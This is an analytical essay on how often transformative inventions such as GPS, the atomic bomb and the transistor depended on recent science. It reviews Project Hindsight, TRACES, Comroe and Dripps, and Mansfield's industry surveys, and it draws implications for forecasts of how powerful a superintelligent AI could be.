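# How often transformative inventions relied on new science, and what that implies for superintelligence

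## What counts as new science and what counts as a known principle

A transformative invention is a technology that changed how a large part of the economy, medicine or war works, such as the steam engine, antibiotics, nuclear weapons or satellite navigation. Some followed within a few years of a scientific discovery. Others combined effects that had been known for generations, and a few worked for decades before anyone could explain why. Historians, economists and science officials have argued since the 1940s about which pattern is most common, largely because governments wanted to know whether undirected research (done to extend knowledge, not to solve an assigned practical problem) eventually leads to products.

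The question now also matters to AI forecasters trying to judge how powerful a superintelligence would be, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including research and design. If decisive technologies have usually needed new discoveries, its power depends on how fast it can make them, and so partly on how fast experiments run. Otherwise, its power depends on how well it can design and build with existing knowledge. The extreme form of this second case is exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physical law what devices are possible before anyone can build them.

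### Three dates for one invention

An invention usually exploits a phenomenon, which is a repeatable natural effect such as nuclear fission or the expansion of steam. The dates to distinguish are when someone discovered the phenomenon, when someone explained it, and when a device using it first worked.

Discovery, explanation and use can come in almost any order. Fission followed the textbook order. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the splitting of uranium in 1939, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks, and the first reactor ran in 1942. With radio, the theory came first. As Mills and Mills recount in *The Science Before the War* (2020), James Clerk Maxwell had a mathematical model of electromagnetism in 1864. Heinrich Hertz produced the waves it implied only in the late 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi was signalling with them by the mid-1890s. Aspirin, an example from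 Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear* (2020), went on sale in 1899, but nobody explained how it worked until 1971.

New science means a phenomenon or theory first published no more than 20 years before the first working version of the invention. Known principles are older phenomena and theories, and practical rules that people used without any theory. The lag is the number of years between the publication of a discovery and the first working device that uses it. Radio counts as new science because Hertz's discovery of radio waves was less than ten years old, even though Maxwell's equations were about thirty. Aspirin counts as a known principle because people had long taken willow bark for pain and fever, and the explanation of how aspirin works, published in 1971, came too late to help anyone make the drug in 1899.

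The 20-year cut-off is a convention, so it is useful to check the results against cut-offs of 10 and 50 years. If an invention changes category between those two, its classification depends mostly on the choice of cut-off.

The lag between a scientific discovery and an invention also depends on which date marks the end of the lag. Jon Gertner writes in Science News' *What made the last century's great innovations possible?* that the first transistor, from 1947, changed little at the time. Manufacturers couldn't make a dependable version until the mid-1950s, and the design behind nearly all of today's transistors dates from 1959. Measuring to the date of mass use would lengthen almost every lag and make the science look older than it was when inventors first used it.

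Choosing the starting point is harder. Mills and Mills begin the story of the atomic bomb in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen particles jiggling in water. Einstein explained the motion in 1905, which helped establish that atoms exist and contributed to the physics that led to fission. The lag to Hiroshima is 118 years counting from Brown, but only six counting from Hahn and Strassmann's discovery of fission. Brown's connection to the bomb is real, but historians can trace such connections back indefinitely, and by that standard no invention ever used new science. The better rule is to start from the most recent phenomenon or theory that the device itself uses, which makes the bomb one of the clearest cases of new science.

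The definitions above don't settle every case. George Boole published his algebra of logic in 1847. In 1937 Claude Shannon proved that this algebra describes circuits of electrical relays, and the first electronic computers followed within a decade. Shannon's proof could count as a new theory or as recombination (making an invention by joining existing components or methods in a new way).

### The linear model and its critics

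Most people who debate this question argue for or against the linear model, in which basic research leads to applied research, which leads to products. The model is usually associated with Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research and wrote the 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier*. In *Completing the Bush Model*, the political scientist Donald Stokes separates two claims in that report. The first defines basic research as research that "is performed without thought of practical ends", and the second is that basic research sets the pace of technological improvement. A few years after Bush's report, the new National Science Foundation listed the stages in order and wrote that each "depends upon the preceding", in a passage that Works in Progress reprints. It warned that without basic research, applied work would shrink to "minor improvements and refinements of obsolete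 processes and equipment".

It is doubtful that any government or company ever operated on this basis. The historian David Edgerton, in *The 'Haldane Principle' and other invented traditions in science policy*, argues that academics invented the linear model in the 1980s as an account of the past. It is hard to accept that the idea itself is so recent, because the Foundation's text had it in print by the early 1950s. But the text was an agency's case for its own budget, so it is weak evidence of how products came about, and Edgerton's complaint about the history could still be right.

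Bush's own argument was less simple than the linear model, since it seems to appeal to both new science and known principles. He warned that a nation dependent on others for its "new basic scientific knowledge" would fall behind in industry (quoted in Tufts Now, 2025). But he credited the technical successes of the war to "a large backlog of scientific data" from the years before it, as Mills and Mills point out in his defence. A backlog is, or at least can be, a stock of known principles. Someone could accept every step of the linear model and still think that inventors mostly draw on science several decades old, and that the reason to pay for research today is to add to the stock that later inventors will use.

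The rival view is that technology mostly grows out of earlier technology, and often prompts the science. In *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), the engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that design is the central process in innovation. Engineers start with a possible product, use what they already know, then look up what others know, and turn to new research only when both fall short. On this view, most of the science in an invention is already known. Research can still enter at any stage, and problems in production or use prompt more of it.

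In *Invention*, a chapter of *The Shock of the Old*, Edgerton notes that people flew before there was aeronautical engineering, took photographs long before there was any theory of the photographic process, made specialised metals before metallurgy, and made solid-state devices before solid-state physics. He accepts X-rays and atomic weapons as good examples of academic research leading to technology. He rejects the cavity magnetron (the generator of high-power radio waves used in wartime radar), which was in use before academics studied it. He also rejects the laser, because the American military had guided and stimulated the academic work. He adds that most invention has always taken place far from university laboratories.

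These arguments are strong against universities as the source of technology, but weaker against science as the source. Photography had no theory behind it, but it relied on the darkening of silver salts in light, which chemists had described in the eighteenth century. The military's steering of laser research shows who wanted the result, but not how old the physics was. And the places where most invention happens may be a poor guide to where the few transformative inventions came from. Edgerton replies to this last point that standard lists of important technologies already lean toward the fields academics are proud of. He is probably right, which is a problem for anyone trying to count transformative inventions.

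Works in Progress proposes that inventors can work beyond what science has explained, but not far beyond. Thomas Edison tested thousands of filament materials, but he knew from circuit theory that he wanted one with high resistance. Bell Labs revised its theory of semiconductors several times while building the transistor, each time because experiments hadn't gone as expected. When the explanation and the working device develop together like this, asking which came first isn't very informative.

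### Three questions that people run together

Much of this dispute comes from people answering different questions. Some ask whether the invention drew on science at all, some whether that science was recent, and others whether the invention would have failed without it. A yes to one question implies very little about the others.

Evidence tends to address only one of three questions at a time: whether an invention used science, whether that science was recent, and whether the invention needed it. Citation distance, the number of citation steps from a patent to the nearest scientific paper, measures use. Project Hindsight, a 1960s US Defense Department study that traced weapons back to the research behind them, was mostly about recency. Mills and Mills's claim that the Manhattan Project is inconceivable without undirected science is about necessity, with no limit on the science's age.

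Whether an invention merely used science hardly matters for a forecast about superintelligence, because such a system would start with the whole published record. Discovery would be the bottleneck if inventions needed recent science.

### Satellite navigation under each question

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a common example of abstract science becoming useful. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position, and a receiver calculates its location from how long the signals took to arrive. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so the clocks have to be extremely accurate. GPS World's *Inside the box* gives their error as about 10 nanoseconds over a day, or 3 metres of range. The physicist Neil Ashby wrote in 1993 that the system relies on the principles of relativity and the stability of modern atomic clocks.

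On use, the answer is easy. A clock in orbit runs slow because it is moving and fast because gravity is weaker up there. Compared with a clock on the ground, its fractional change in rate is roughly

$$\frac{\Delta f}{f} \approx \frac{GM}{c^2}\left(\frac{1}{R}-\frac{1}{r}\right)-\frac{v^2}{2c^2}$$

where $M$ is the Earth's mass, $R$ its radius, $r$ the radius of the orbit, $v$ the satellite's speed, $G$ the gravitational constant and $c$ the speed of light. For a GPS satellite the gravity term is worth about 45 microseconds gained per day and the speed term about 7 lost, so the clock gains about 38. Ashby (2002), in *Relativity and the Global Positioning System*, put the effects at about 10,000 times too large to ignore. Engineers therefore set each clock slightly slow before launch, at 10.22999999543 megahertz instead of 10.23.

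It is less obvious how much of Einstein's theory goes into that number. *The global positioning system, relativity, and extraterrestrial navigation* (Ashby and Nelson, 2009) derives it from a metric, a formula for intervals in curved spacetime whose mathematics goes back to Bernhard Riemann's geometry of the 1850s. But *GPS and Relativity*, by Fliegel and DiEsposti, two engineers at the Aerospace Corporation, derives the gravity term without curved geometry, from the energy of a photon and the principle that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Einstein had used that kind of argument before he finished general relativity in 1915. So the popular story that traces satellite navigation back to Riemann describes one good way to do the calculation, but there are others.

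For recency, a reasonable reference date is June 1977, when the NTS-2 test satellite carried the first caesium clock into orbit.

| Ingredient | In print | Years before 1977 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Riemann's geometry | 1868 | 109 |
| Special relativity | 1905 | 72 |
| General relativity | 1915 | 62 |
| Magnetic resonance in atomic beams (caesium clocks) | 1938 | 39 |
| Optical pumping of atoms (rubidium clocks) | 1950 | 27 |

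Satellite navigation counts as an invention from known principles because all the science described here was more than 20 years old. With a 50-year cut-off, the clock physics would count as new science, but relativity still would not. The classification also depends on what one calls the invention. The first practical caesium clock ran in 1955, 17 years after the atomic-beam work, so the clock by itself counts as relying on new science. GPS came 22 years after that clock and used caesium clocks as a component.

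GPS positioning needs relativity less than people often claim. They say that without it, positions would drift by about 11 kilometres a day, the distance light travels in 38 microseconds. But according to GPS World, a receiver uses signals from four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and the error in its own cheap clock. If all the satellite clocks ran fast by the same amount, the shared error would become part of the receiver's estimated clock error, and its position would be unchanged. The GPS time service would be ruined, since its users expect accuracy of 100 nanoseconds. Positions would also suffer, because real orbits are slightly elliptical and each clock speeds up and slows down along its path, which can add about 15 metres of range error.

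A GPS designed without knowledge of relativity would therefore have worked badly at first, but its designers would very likely have discovered the clock error soon. Ashby's *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks* reports that when NTS-2 was launched, people disagreed about the size and even the sign of the correction, and some doubted that it was needed. The engineers fitted a frequency synthesizer that they could switch on later and let the clock run uncorrected for about 20 days. It ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, against a prediction of 446.5. Engineers who knew nothing about relativity could have corrected the clock using the measured figure alone. Operators now do much the same with rubidium clocks, whose frequency can jump during launch. They measure the rate in orbit and broadcast a correction.

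Later experience supports this. Fliegel and DiEsposti found that the control software left out the full relativistic transformations, and that the resulting error was under a centimetre for users on or near the Earth. They warned that the size of the error depended on how the software weighted its clocks, and that a different tuning could cause errors of many metres. Ashby and Nelson mention a "mysterious" break in clock frequencies whenever operators moved a satellite to a different orbit. The relativistic explanation came only in about 2000, when GPS had been in full service for years. A team without the theory would have had more trouble with the 15-metre wobble, but they could probably have fitted a curve to it, because it repeats every orbit and grows with the orbit's eccentricity.

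There was no similar workaround for the clocks. Even a very good quartz oscillator can drift by a microsecond or so in a day, which adds an error of about 300 metres to a distance measured by radio signal. In the 1960s the US Navy's Transit system did fix ships' positions using the Doppler shift of signals from satellites with quartz oscillators, but a fix took minutes and users often had to wait for a satellite to pass over. That was acceptable for submarines but too slow for aircraft.

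## Studies that traced products back to the research behind them

In the 1960s, the US Defense Department studied 20 military systems, including Transit, to find out where the new ideas in them had come from. It was spending well over a billion dollars a year on research and wanted to know whether the money led to better weapons. *Project Hindsight* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, is the study's final report.

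Studies of this kind all follow roughly the same steps:

1. Pick a finished product that people use.
2. List the advances it needed, or the ones that made it better than the product it replaced.
3. Follow each advance back, through documents and interviews, to whoever first had the idea and showed that it could work.
4. Sort these origins into classes, such as science and technology, or research with and without a practical aim.
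5. Count each class.

Tracing a product back to the research behind it is attractive because researchers have to account for the whole product, including the dull parts, and can't just pick the discoveries that make a good story. But they still have choices to make at every step, and the researchers on two big American studies in the 1960s made different ones at almost every step. Those on one study concluded that recent undirected research had contributed almost nothing, while those on the other traced most of the key work to undirected research.

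### How the Hindsight teams counted

Seven of the 20 systems were missiles. The others included Transit, two torpedoes, two sea mines, a howitzer, a radar, a night-vision scope, a cargo aircraft and a computer for aiming artillery. The organisers chose systems with a comparable predecessor where they could, and the teams looked only at what was new since that predecessor.

The teams were mostly scientists and engineers from military laboratories, and each had about three months per system. They went through the design documents and questioned the engineers. When they saw signs of a new idea, they asked the person using it where it came from, then went to that source and asked again, until they reached the originator.

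The teams counted "events", each a stretch of work in which someone had a new idea and tested whether it was feasible. The department wanted lessons for research managers, so the teams kept events short enough for a single manager to have been in charge of each. The median technology event cost about $45,000 and the median science event about $60,000. Something as large as quantum mechanics could not have been a single event on this scale.

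They documented 710 events and thought a more exhaustive search would have found two to three times as many. As a check, two teams traced the same torpedo separately. One team investigated almost 40% more events, but its list included about 90% of the other team's, and the breakdowns by funding source and cost were nearly the same. So the results probably don't depend much on who did the interviewing. But both teams followed the same rules, so the check doesn't show that the rules were good.

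### What they found

The teams classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Less than 0.5% came from undirected research. People usually quote the figure as 0.3%, or two of the 710 events.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 91% of the events used old science. Hindsight's "science" covered only work that produced theory or data about natural phenomena. If someone built the first device to exploit a new principle, that was technology, and so was making a new material or measuring its properties for a design. Fortunately the teams also recorded how old the underlying science was. Fewer than 16% of the technology events rested on science from after 1935. The rest applied nineteenth-century theory, came out of trial and error, or were inventions that needed no scientific explanation. Adding the science events gives an upper limit on the share of events that drew on post-1935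 science:

$$0.09 + 0.91 \times 0.16 \approx 0.24$$

Most of the systems entered service around 1960, so the 1935 cut-off included science up to about 25 years old. Using the 20-year limit for new science would probably lower the share to a bit below 24%, still far more than 0.3%. This share is also the better measure of how much these weapons relied on recent discoveries, because it counts research regardless of why it was done.

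Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, thought recent science had mostly helped by explaining things engineers were already doing. Radar designers had trouble separating signals from noise, which led to research on filter theory and then to much better radars. Noisy torpedo propellers led to research on cavitation (the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water) and then to quieter propellers. He called this science a "mop-up" effort. In all 20 systems, he knew of only two cases where recent science had suggested a fundamentally different way of doing something. These were solid-state devices, such as the transistor, and the thermal battery, which stays inert until heat melts its electrolyte.

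He also found that no single event, or small group of events, accounted for much of the improvement in a typical system. A markedly better howitzer took five to seven events, among them a better steel and a way of welding aluminium. Going from the first Minuteman missile to the second took about 50. For most systems the teams uncovered between 100 and 150 contributions, more than they had time to trace.

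Isenson used this to justify giving every event the same weight. He argued that the transistor would have been little use in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors were still large and leaky and the power came from lead storage batteries. This is a reasonable argument that each part was necessary, but it doesn't show that the parts were equally hard to replace. Engineers who want a smaller capacitor know what to look for, and there are usually several ways to get one. It is much less obvious how anyone would have looked for the transistor without a theory of electrons in solids.

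### Old principles still required new experiments

The timing of the events is relevant to exploratory engineering because roughly a third of the new knowledge appeared only after work on the system had begun. For the second Minuteman, 60% of the events came after engineering development had started.

In at least three cases (the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 cargo aircraft), the department went ahead only after being assured that all the necessary science and technology was in hand. Hindsight's event charts show that the assurances were wrong. Isenson explains that designers judge a new system by extrapolating from ones they have built, and the further they extrapolate, the more often they are too optimistic. When they are, somebody has to do research to close the gap.

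Most of the gaps were in technology, not physics. Even when the principles were a century old, people might still need to build and test things to learn how a particular alloy, propellant or bearing behaved. So even if an invention counts as resting on known principles, a good engineer could not necessarily have designed it on paper. Better calculation could plausibly have removed some of these surprises for problems like structural loads, but this is less plausible for materials nobody had made yet. The event counts don't show how many surprises were of each kind.

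### What the time window left out

If the older system had already used a cruder form of a technology, the teams traced the technology back only to the date of that system, generally after 1945. Otherwise, they stopped at about 1945. For science, they accepted events from as early as 1935, so the count could not include Christian Doppler's 1842 description of the effect behind Transit.

The window especially undercounted undirected research. Hindsight itself estimated that basic research on an assigned problem took a median of nine years to reach a weapon, while undirected research could take 20 years or more. A cut-off of 1935 for systems designed in the 1950s was bound to miss a lot of work that takes 20 or 30 years to be used. These lags are probably underestimates too, because a discovery that took 40 years to reach a weapon fell outside the window, so nobody measured its lag.

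Isenson acknowledged most of this. He warned readers not to draw conclusions about the long-term value of undirected research, and wrote that the uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law in these systems, if counted, would far outnumber the recent events. He doubted that anyone could have developed the transistor without wave mechanics, nuclear power without the work of Marie Curie and Enrico Fermi, or radio without the work of Maxwell and Hertz. He also expected that a study of the first atomic bomb would have come out differently, with a few events by a few physicists accounting for most of the result.

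This is consistent with his main finding, which was only about recent science. The old physics mostly reached engineers through their education. Isenson concluded that engineers work largely with the science they learned as undergraduates, and the teams noticed that many of the reference books engineers used most were at least 15 years old. A trace based on interviews will mostly miss this older science, because few engineers would think to name Maxwell when asked where they got an idea.

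The short window seems reasonable, given what the department wanted to know. A 50-year window ending in 1967 would include early work on engines and wings that the older aircraft and missiles had also used, and science used by both generations can't explain why the newer one is better. When engineers are improving a technology that already works, a study with a 20-year window would probably find little basic science in almost any decade. The case for a short window is much weaker for the first aircraft or the first missile, which had no earlier generation to compare with.

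### TRACES and the opposite answer

The National Science Foundation, whose job was to fund undirected research, paid for a study of its own. The IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES, 1968) covers five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramic magnets used in electronics), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (trapping reactive molecules in frozen gas to study them).

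The institute's researchers charted the history of each innovation, going as far back as the 1850s. They sorted the key events into undirected research (which they called nonmission research), mission-oriented research, and development and application. About 70% of the events were undirected research. They concluded that all five innovations had originated in undirected research.

"Origins" is a weak claim when the chart can start a century earlier, as with Robert Brown's pollen and the atomic bomb. The dates are more informative:

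| Years before the innovation | Undirected events already past | Mission-oriented events already past |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

Undirected research was most concentrated between 30 and 20 years before the innovation, when 40% of it took place. 70% of it was finished 20 years before the innovation. So in the study most favourable to undirected research, most of that research was already a known principle when the innovation arrived. Only the remaining 30% counts as new science. Since undirected research made up 70% of all the events, that is about 21% of the total. With a 10-year cut-off, the share drops to about 10%. Some of the mission-oriented research may also have been new science, so these figures are a minimum for new science as a whole.

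The 21% from TRACES is probably close to the 24% from Hindsight only by coincidence. The Hindsight figure includes any event that used post-1935 science, whatever its purpose, while the TRACES figure includes only undirected research.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the window

People often put the disagreement down to the different time windows. The TRACES dates make it possible to check this roughly. Suppose one throws out every event from more than 20 years before the innovation. Of every 100 events, about 21 undirected ones survive. At most 30 others survive, because there were only 30 to begin with. The undirected share of what remains is then at least

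$$\frac{21}{21+30} \approx 41\%$$

The shorter window could therefore lower the undirected share from 70% to about 41%, but not to 0.3%. Hindsight's window for science was also longer than 20 years for most systems, so other differences between the studies must explain most of the gap.

One obvious reason the two studies' results differ is their choice of products. The Hindsight systems were mostly better versions of existing weapons, while the TRACES innovations were mostly the first of their kind. Two of the five TRACES innovations, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are research tools, so it isn't surprising that scientists pursuing their own questions had a large part in developing them. Neither list is a sample of transformative inventions. The contraceptive pill clearly qualifies as transformative, and ferrites and video tape arguably do, but matrix isolation did not change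 a large part of the economy.

The studies also defined "undirected" differently. Hindsight used it, roughly, for small projects by one or two investigators that were not clearly part of a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission. After 1945 the military funded a great deal of university physics, usually with some rationale. A physicist's work on noise could therefore be classed as directed, even if curiosity motivated it, because the Navy was paying for a radar programme. Hindsight's teams tried to limit this by counting work as directed only if it addressed a recognisable problem, not just a vague possible use. TRACES classified research by whether the researcher was seeking knowledge or an application.

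Differences in how the studies defined an event also shifted the results in the same direction. Measuring how a ferrite's magnetism changed with its composition could have counted as technology in one study and undirected research in the other. TRACES also collected "key" events, and people compiling a history of key events tend to remember discoveries and leave out improvements in manufacturing. The Hindsight teams looked for those improvements and kept counting through engineering development, when many of them occur.

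### Whether the sponsors got the answers they wanted

Each sponsor got results that suited it. The Defense Department had spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, against about $6 billion by industry and other agencies. If useful research had been proportional to spending, industry and other agencies would have funded around 40% of the events. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering put the actual figure at about 5%, once it included research that defence contractors had paid for, and said that the department would keep asking for resources for its own broad programmes.

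Isenson acknowledged that investigators from military laboratories might favour their own laboratories' work. He thought companies offset this bias because they were keener to supply evidence of their contributions and had better records.

The wording of the results also came under pressure. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in *Science* in 1966 that a draft had described the contribution of recent undirected science as "very small". The National Science Foundation and the White House's Office of Science and Technology raised concerns, and the department rewrote the passage to emphasise that science had contributed most when it was oriented towards a need. No one has shown that the counts were changed.

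The choice of products and time periods could give the sponsors results that suited them, without any tampering with the counts. A study that traces upgraded missiles back only to 1945 will find military engineering, while one that traces the electron microscope back to the 1850s will find physics.

In 1973 the Battelle research institute did a follow-up to TRACES for the National Science Foundation, adding cases such as the heart pacemaker and hybrid grains. Its researchers separated decisive events from merely significant ones. Undirected research accounted for a smaller share of events than in TRACES, and a still smaller share of the decisive ones. The National Science Foundation had also sponsored TRACES, which is some evidence that the choice of cases and the counting rules affected the results more than the sponsor did.

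### Tracing medical advances

In 1976, the American physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published the best-known tracing study in medicine. They started from the ten most important advances in treating heart and lung disease. According to *Necessary, but Not Sufficient* (2018), a review of how to judge the benefits of animal research, Comroe and Dripps linked about 2,500 publications to these advances and then picked out the ones they considered essential. Of these, 41% had no clinical aim at the time, and 62% reported basic research.

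The two percentages differ because an article could be both basic and clinically oriented. Since 62% of the articles were basic and only 41% lacked a clinical aim, at least 21% were both. Such an article might have investigated how a disease process worked because its author wanted to treat the disease. Hindsight's classifiers would have called that directed research, so 41% is a closer measure than 62% of how much medicine depended on curiosity-driven research.

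Neither number is likely to be reliable. Richard Smith attacked the study in 1987 as unscientific and asked for bigger and better ones. In *From bedside to bench* (2010), Grant, Green and Mason tried to repeat it for the intensive care of newborn babies. They concluded that the original method, as reported, was "not repeatable, reliable or valid". This is a more serious problem than any with Hindsight's window, because people who disagree with the 1945 cutoff can still apply it. If nobody else can work out which papers were "essential", the percentages mostly reflect the judgement of two people who wanted more money for basic research.

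Grant and colleagues then tried another method. They surveyed experts to choose the five most important advances in newborn intensive care, and used publication databases to identify the research behind them. They traced this research back about 17 years and classed between 2% and 21% of it as basic. They warned against reading too much into this result. Their caution seems justified, because newborn care might differ from heart surgery, and 17 years is too short to reach the period in which TRACES found most of its undirected research. The review of animal research also describes a later study of two modern drugs, ipilimumab for cancer and ivacaftor for cystic fibrosis, in which the most influential work spanned 46 and 47 years, so a 17-year search would miss well over half of it.

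The failed replication therefore gives little reason to replace 62% with a specific lower number, but it does show that the old figure is weak evidence. That matters because people have used it to argue for higher spending. In Britain, basic research rose from 42% of the research councils' civil spending in 1991/92 to 61% in 1998/99. Grant and colleagues didn't think that Comroe and Dripps had directly caused this shift, but they noted that its supporters often cited similar arguments.

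### Starting from discoveries instead of products

All these studies start with successes, so they can't show how often a discovery leads to anything. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (2006) describes a study that started with discoveries and followed them forwards. It covered 101 articles, published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading basic-science journals, that clearly promised a major use in treating or preventing disease. By 2003, 27 of the technologies had been tested in a published randomised trial, and 19 had a positive result in at least one. Five were licensed for clinical use, and only one was widely used.

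Twenty-odd years of follow-up might be too short for some of the others, given the lags seen in the tracing studies. Even so, a success rate of 1% to 5% is low for papers whose authors already had an application in mind. Comroe and Dripps could still be roughly right, because basic research could lie behind most of the best treatments even if most basic discoveries, including promising ones, never become treatments.

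This asymmetry matters for forecasts based on tracing results. Even if a quarter of some set of advances came from new science, doubling the number of discoveries would not necessarily double the number of those advances, because it also depends on how many discoveries survive trials, manufacturing problems and competition from existing methods. Industry involvement seems to help a lot. In the same study, papers with an industry author were about ten times as likely to lead to experiments in humans, though the companies may have been good at picking discoveries that were going to work anyway rather than at developing them.

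### A small share of events can still be decisive

The percentages from the tracing studies are all shares of events or papers, not of inventions. Measuring the share of inventions instead can reverse the conclusion about how often they relied on new science.

Suppose a missile needed 100 advances, one of which was the transistor. If we count advances, the missile is 1% new science, but if we date it by the newest science in it, the whole missile counts as new science. Hindsight lists four groups of scientific work that stood out because so many of the systems relied on them: transistors and their associated miniature components, information and filter theory, inertial guidance, and rocket engines and propellants. The artillery computer, the Minuteman guidance computers and the Transit satellites all used transistors within about 20 years of the transistor's invention.

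If we counted systems instead of events in the same records, a majority would quite likely fall under new science. The howitzer would not, since its improvements came from better steel, welding and propellant manufacture. The sea mines are harder to classify without going through their events one by one.

Counting the systems that used an invention has the opposite weakness. It gives the transistor full credit for a missile even if the designers could have managed without it. Earlier guided missiles had flown with vacuum tubes, and some of the Hindsight systems could presumably have been built without transistors, though they would have been heavier and less reliable. It is harder to see how tubes could have worked in Minuteman's computer, which had to be small enough to fit in the missile and dependable enough to run continuously in a silo.

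## Whether the inventions would have come without recent research

Tracing a missile's guidance computer back to the transistor shows that the designers used the transistor, but not what they would have done without it. This kind of tracing therefore can't distinguish an indispensable discovery from one that had several adequate substitutes.

Even a necessary discovery may not explain much about when an invention arrived. Gelijns and Rosenberg (1995), in *The Changing Nature of Medical Technology Development*, point out that Christiaan Huygens worked out the basic science of light transmission in the seventeenth century. Doctors did not get fibre-optic endoscopes until the 1950s and 1960s because the instruments also required much better optical glass and a lot of applied physics and engineering.

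The answer also depends on whether one imagines removing the knowledge itself, which could rule an invention out, or just one discoverer, which might delay it by months. Nobody could have built an atomic bomb without knowing about fission, but the Manhattan Project didn't need Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in particular. Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavle Savić were studying the products of irradiated uranium in Paris in 1938, and some group would very likely have recognised fission within a few years without Hahn and Strassmann.

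A good test compares similar fields or firms that received different amounts of research for reasons unrelated to how promising they were. Sampat (2011), in *The Impact of Publicly Funded Biomedical and Health Research*, notes that diseases where people expect progress may attract more money, so a simple correlation would count progress that was coming anyway as an effect of the money. Researchers also have to count inventions that cite no science and wait long enough for inventions to appear. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) still lists how to construct credible counterfactuals for public research funding as an open question.

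### Mansfield asked the companies

The simplest approach is to ask the people who made the products. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, drew a random sample of 76 major American firms in seven manufacturing industries, which accounted for about a third of those industries' sales. He asked their research executives what share of the products and processes the firms had introduced between 1975 and 1985 could not have been developed without a delay of a year or more in the absence of recent academic research. He counted research as recent if it occurred within 15 years of the innovation's first commercial introduction.

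| Industry | New products | New processes | Mean lag from research to market (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs | 27% | 29% | 8.8 |
| Instruments | 16% | 2% | 4.2 |
| Metals | 13% | 12% | 9.8 |
| Information processing | 11% | 11% | 7.0 |
| Electrical equipment | 6% | 3% | 5.3 |
| Chemicals | 4% | 2% | 6.8 |
| Oil | 1% | 1% | no reliable data |
| Mean | 11% | 9% | 7.0 |

The firms said they could have developed a further 8% of products and 6% of processes without the research, but only with much more time and money.

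Leaving out drugs lowers the averages to about 8.5% of products and 5% of processes. But only six of the 76 firms were drug companies. Mansfield also found that firms spending a larger share of their sales on research reported more dependence on academic work for their products. Once he allowed for this, the differences between industries were no longer statistically significant. So drugs might stand out partly because drug companies do a lot of research and keep up with the journals.

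Mansfield's update, also called *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1998), covered 77 firms from 1986 to 1994 and replaced the oil industry with machinery. The overall results were very similar. According to AcaWiki's summary, the share of products and processes that depended on recent academic research was again above 10%, and the lag was shorter than before. Sampat reports that this share was nearly twice as high in drugs and medical products as in other industries. In the first survey it had been about three times as high.

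### A delay of nine years

Mansfield's question was about delay, so a product that would have come 13 months later counts the same as one that would never have come. The firms estimated that the dependent innovations would have taken at least nine years longer on average. Spread over all new products, that is a delay of about

$$0.11 \times 9 \approx 1 \text{ year}$$

The nine-year average combines most products, which would have arrived more or less on time, with a few that would have been very late. It is also a guess about what would have happened without recent research. Mansfield used eight years in his own calculations, and said that a much shorter delay, such as three years, would have changed his results relatively little.

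How much a nine-year delay matters depends on the invention. A nine-year wait for a better polymer is tolerable, but an atomic bomb nine years late would have arrived after the war ended. The length of the delay also depends on who has to do the missing research. Mansfield thought the delays were so long largely because companies had little incentive to do the research themselves. It often seemed of no direct use to them, and when it was useful, they often couldn't keep the benefits. A government in a hurry would presumably have needed less time, and a superintelligence might too.

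### Academic research is not the same as new science

Mansfield's 11% does not measure the share of products that relied on new science, and it could be too high or too low as an estimate of that share.

The figure is too low in that it leaves out discoveries made by companies. Gelijns and Rosenberg describe how physicists at Dornier, a German aircraft manufacturer, were studying why raindrops and micrometeorites pit the surfaces of very fast craft. They found by accident that the resulting shock waves could pass through a human body without harming tissue but would destroy brittle material inside it. Dornier worked with urologists in Munich to turn this finding into the lithotripter, which breaks up kidney stones. The invention came from a recent discovery, but Dornier's own physicists had made it, so the company would have had no reason to credit a university.

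The 15-year limit also pushes the figure down. Mansfield measured the lag to the first sale, which can come years after the first working version. Some people in the drug industry told him that 15 years was too short, and the table supports them. The average lag for drugs was almost nine years even though the survey excluded every lag above 15.

On the other hand, much academic research discovers no new phenomenon and proposes no new theory. *A Review of Edwin Mansfield's Estimate of the Rate of Return* (Webre 1993) describes a follow-up survey in which 66 firms named the academics who had contributed most to their products. Most of the 321 researchers they named worked in applied fields, such as engineering, computer science and chemistry. A better algorithm or a more accurate way to analyse a sample could easily save a company a year without being new science.

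These errors don't obviously cancel. For ordinary industrial products, the true share is probably not far above 20%, since Mansfield's two categories together come to only 19%. But his data can't rule out a higher share in industries where companies do a lot of their own science.

### Where industrial laboratories got their projects

The executives Mansfield surveyed had to imagine what would have happened without the research. In the Carnegie Mellon Survey of 1994, managers of industrial laboratories relied more on memory to report where their projects had come from and what had helped to finish them. *Survey Results on the Influence of University Research on Industrial R&D* (Walsh 2001) reports 1,267 responses from across American manufacturing.

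According to INFORMS's *Impact of Public Research Pervasive Across Manufacturing Sector, Says Management Science Study* (2002), 90% of respondents listed customers as a source of new projects and 74% listed their own manufacturing operations. University research ranked fourth, behind joint ventures, both for starting projects and for completing them. These results are weaker evidence against the need for recent science than they seem, because a hospital can ask for a better scanner without knowing any physics, and the company that builds it may still need a recent discovery.

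*Links and Impacts* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2002) found that public research (the work of universities and government laboratories) helped to complete existing projects about as often as it suggested new ones. That fits Kline and Rosenberg's account of innovation. Companies mostly took knowledge from this research. According to Walsh, 29% of American manufacturing used findings from universities, 22% used new instruments and techniques, and only 8% used prototypes.

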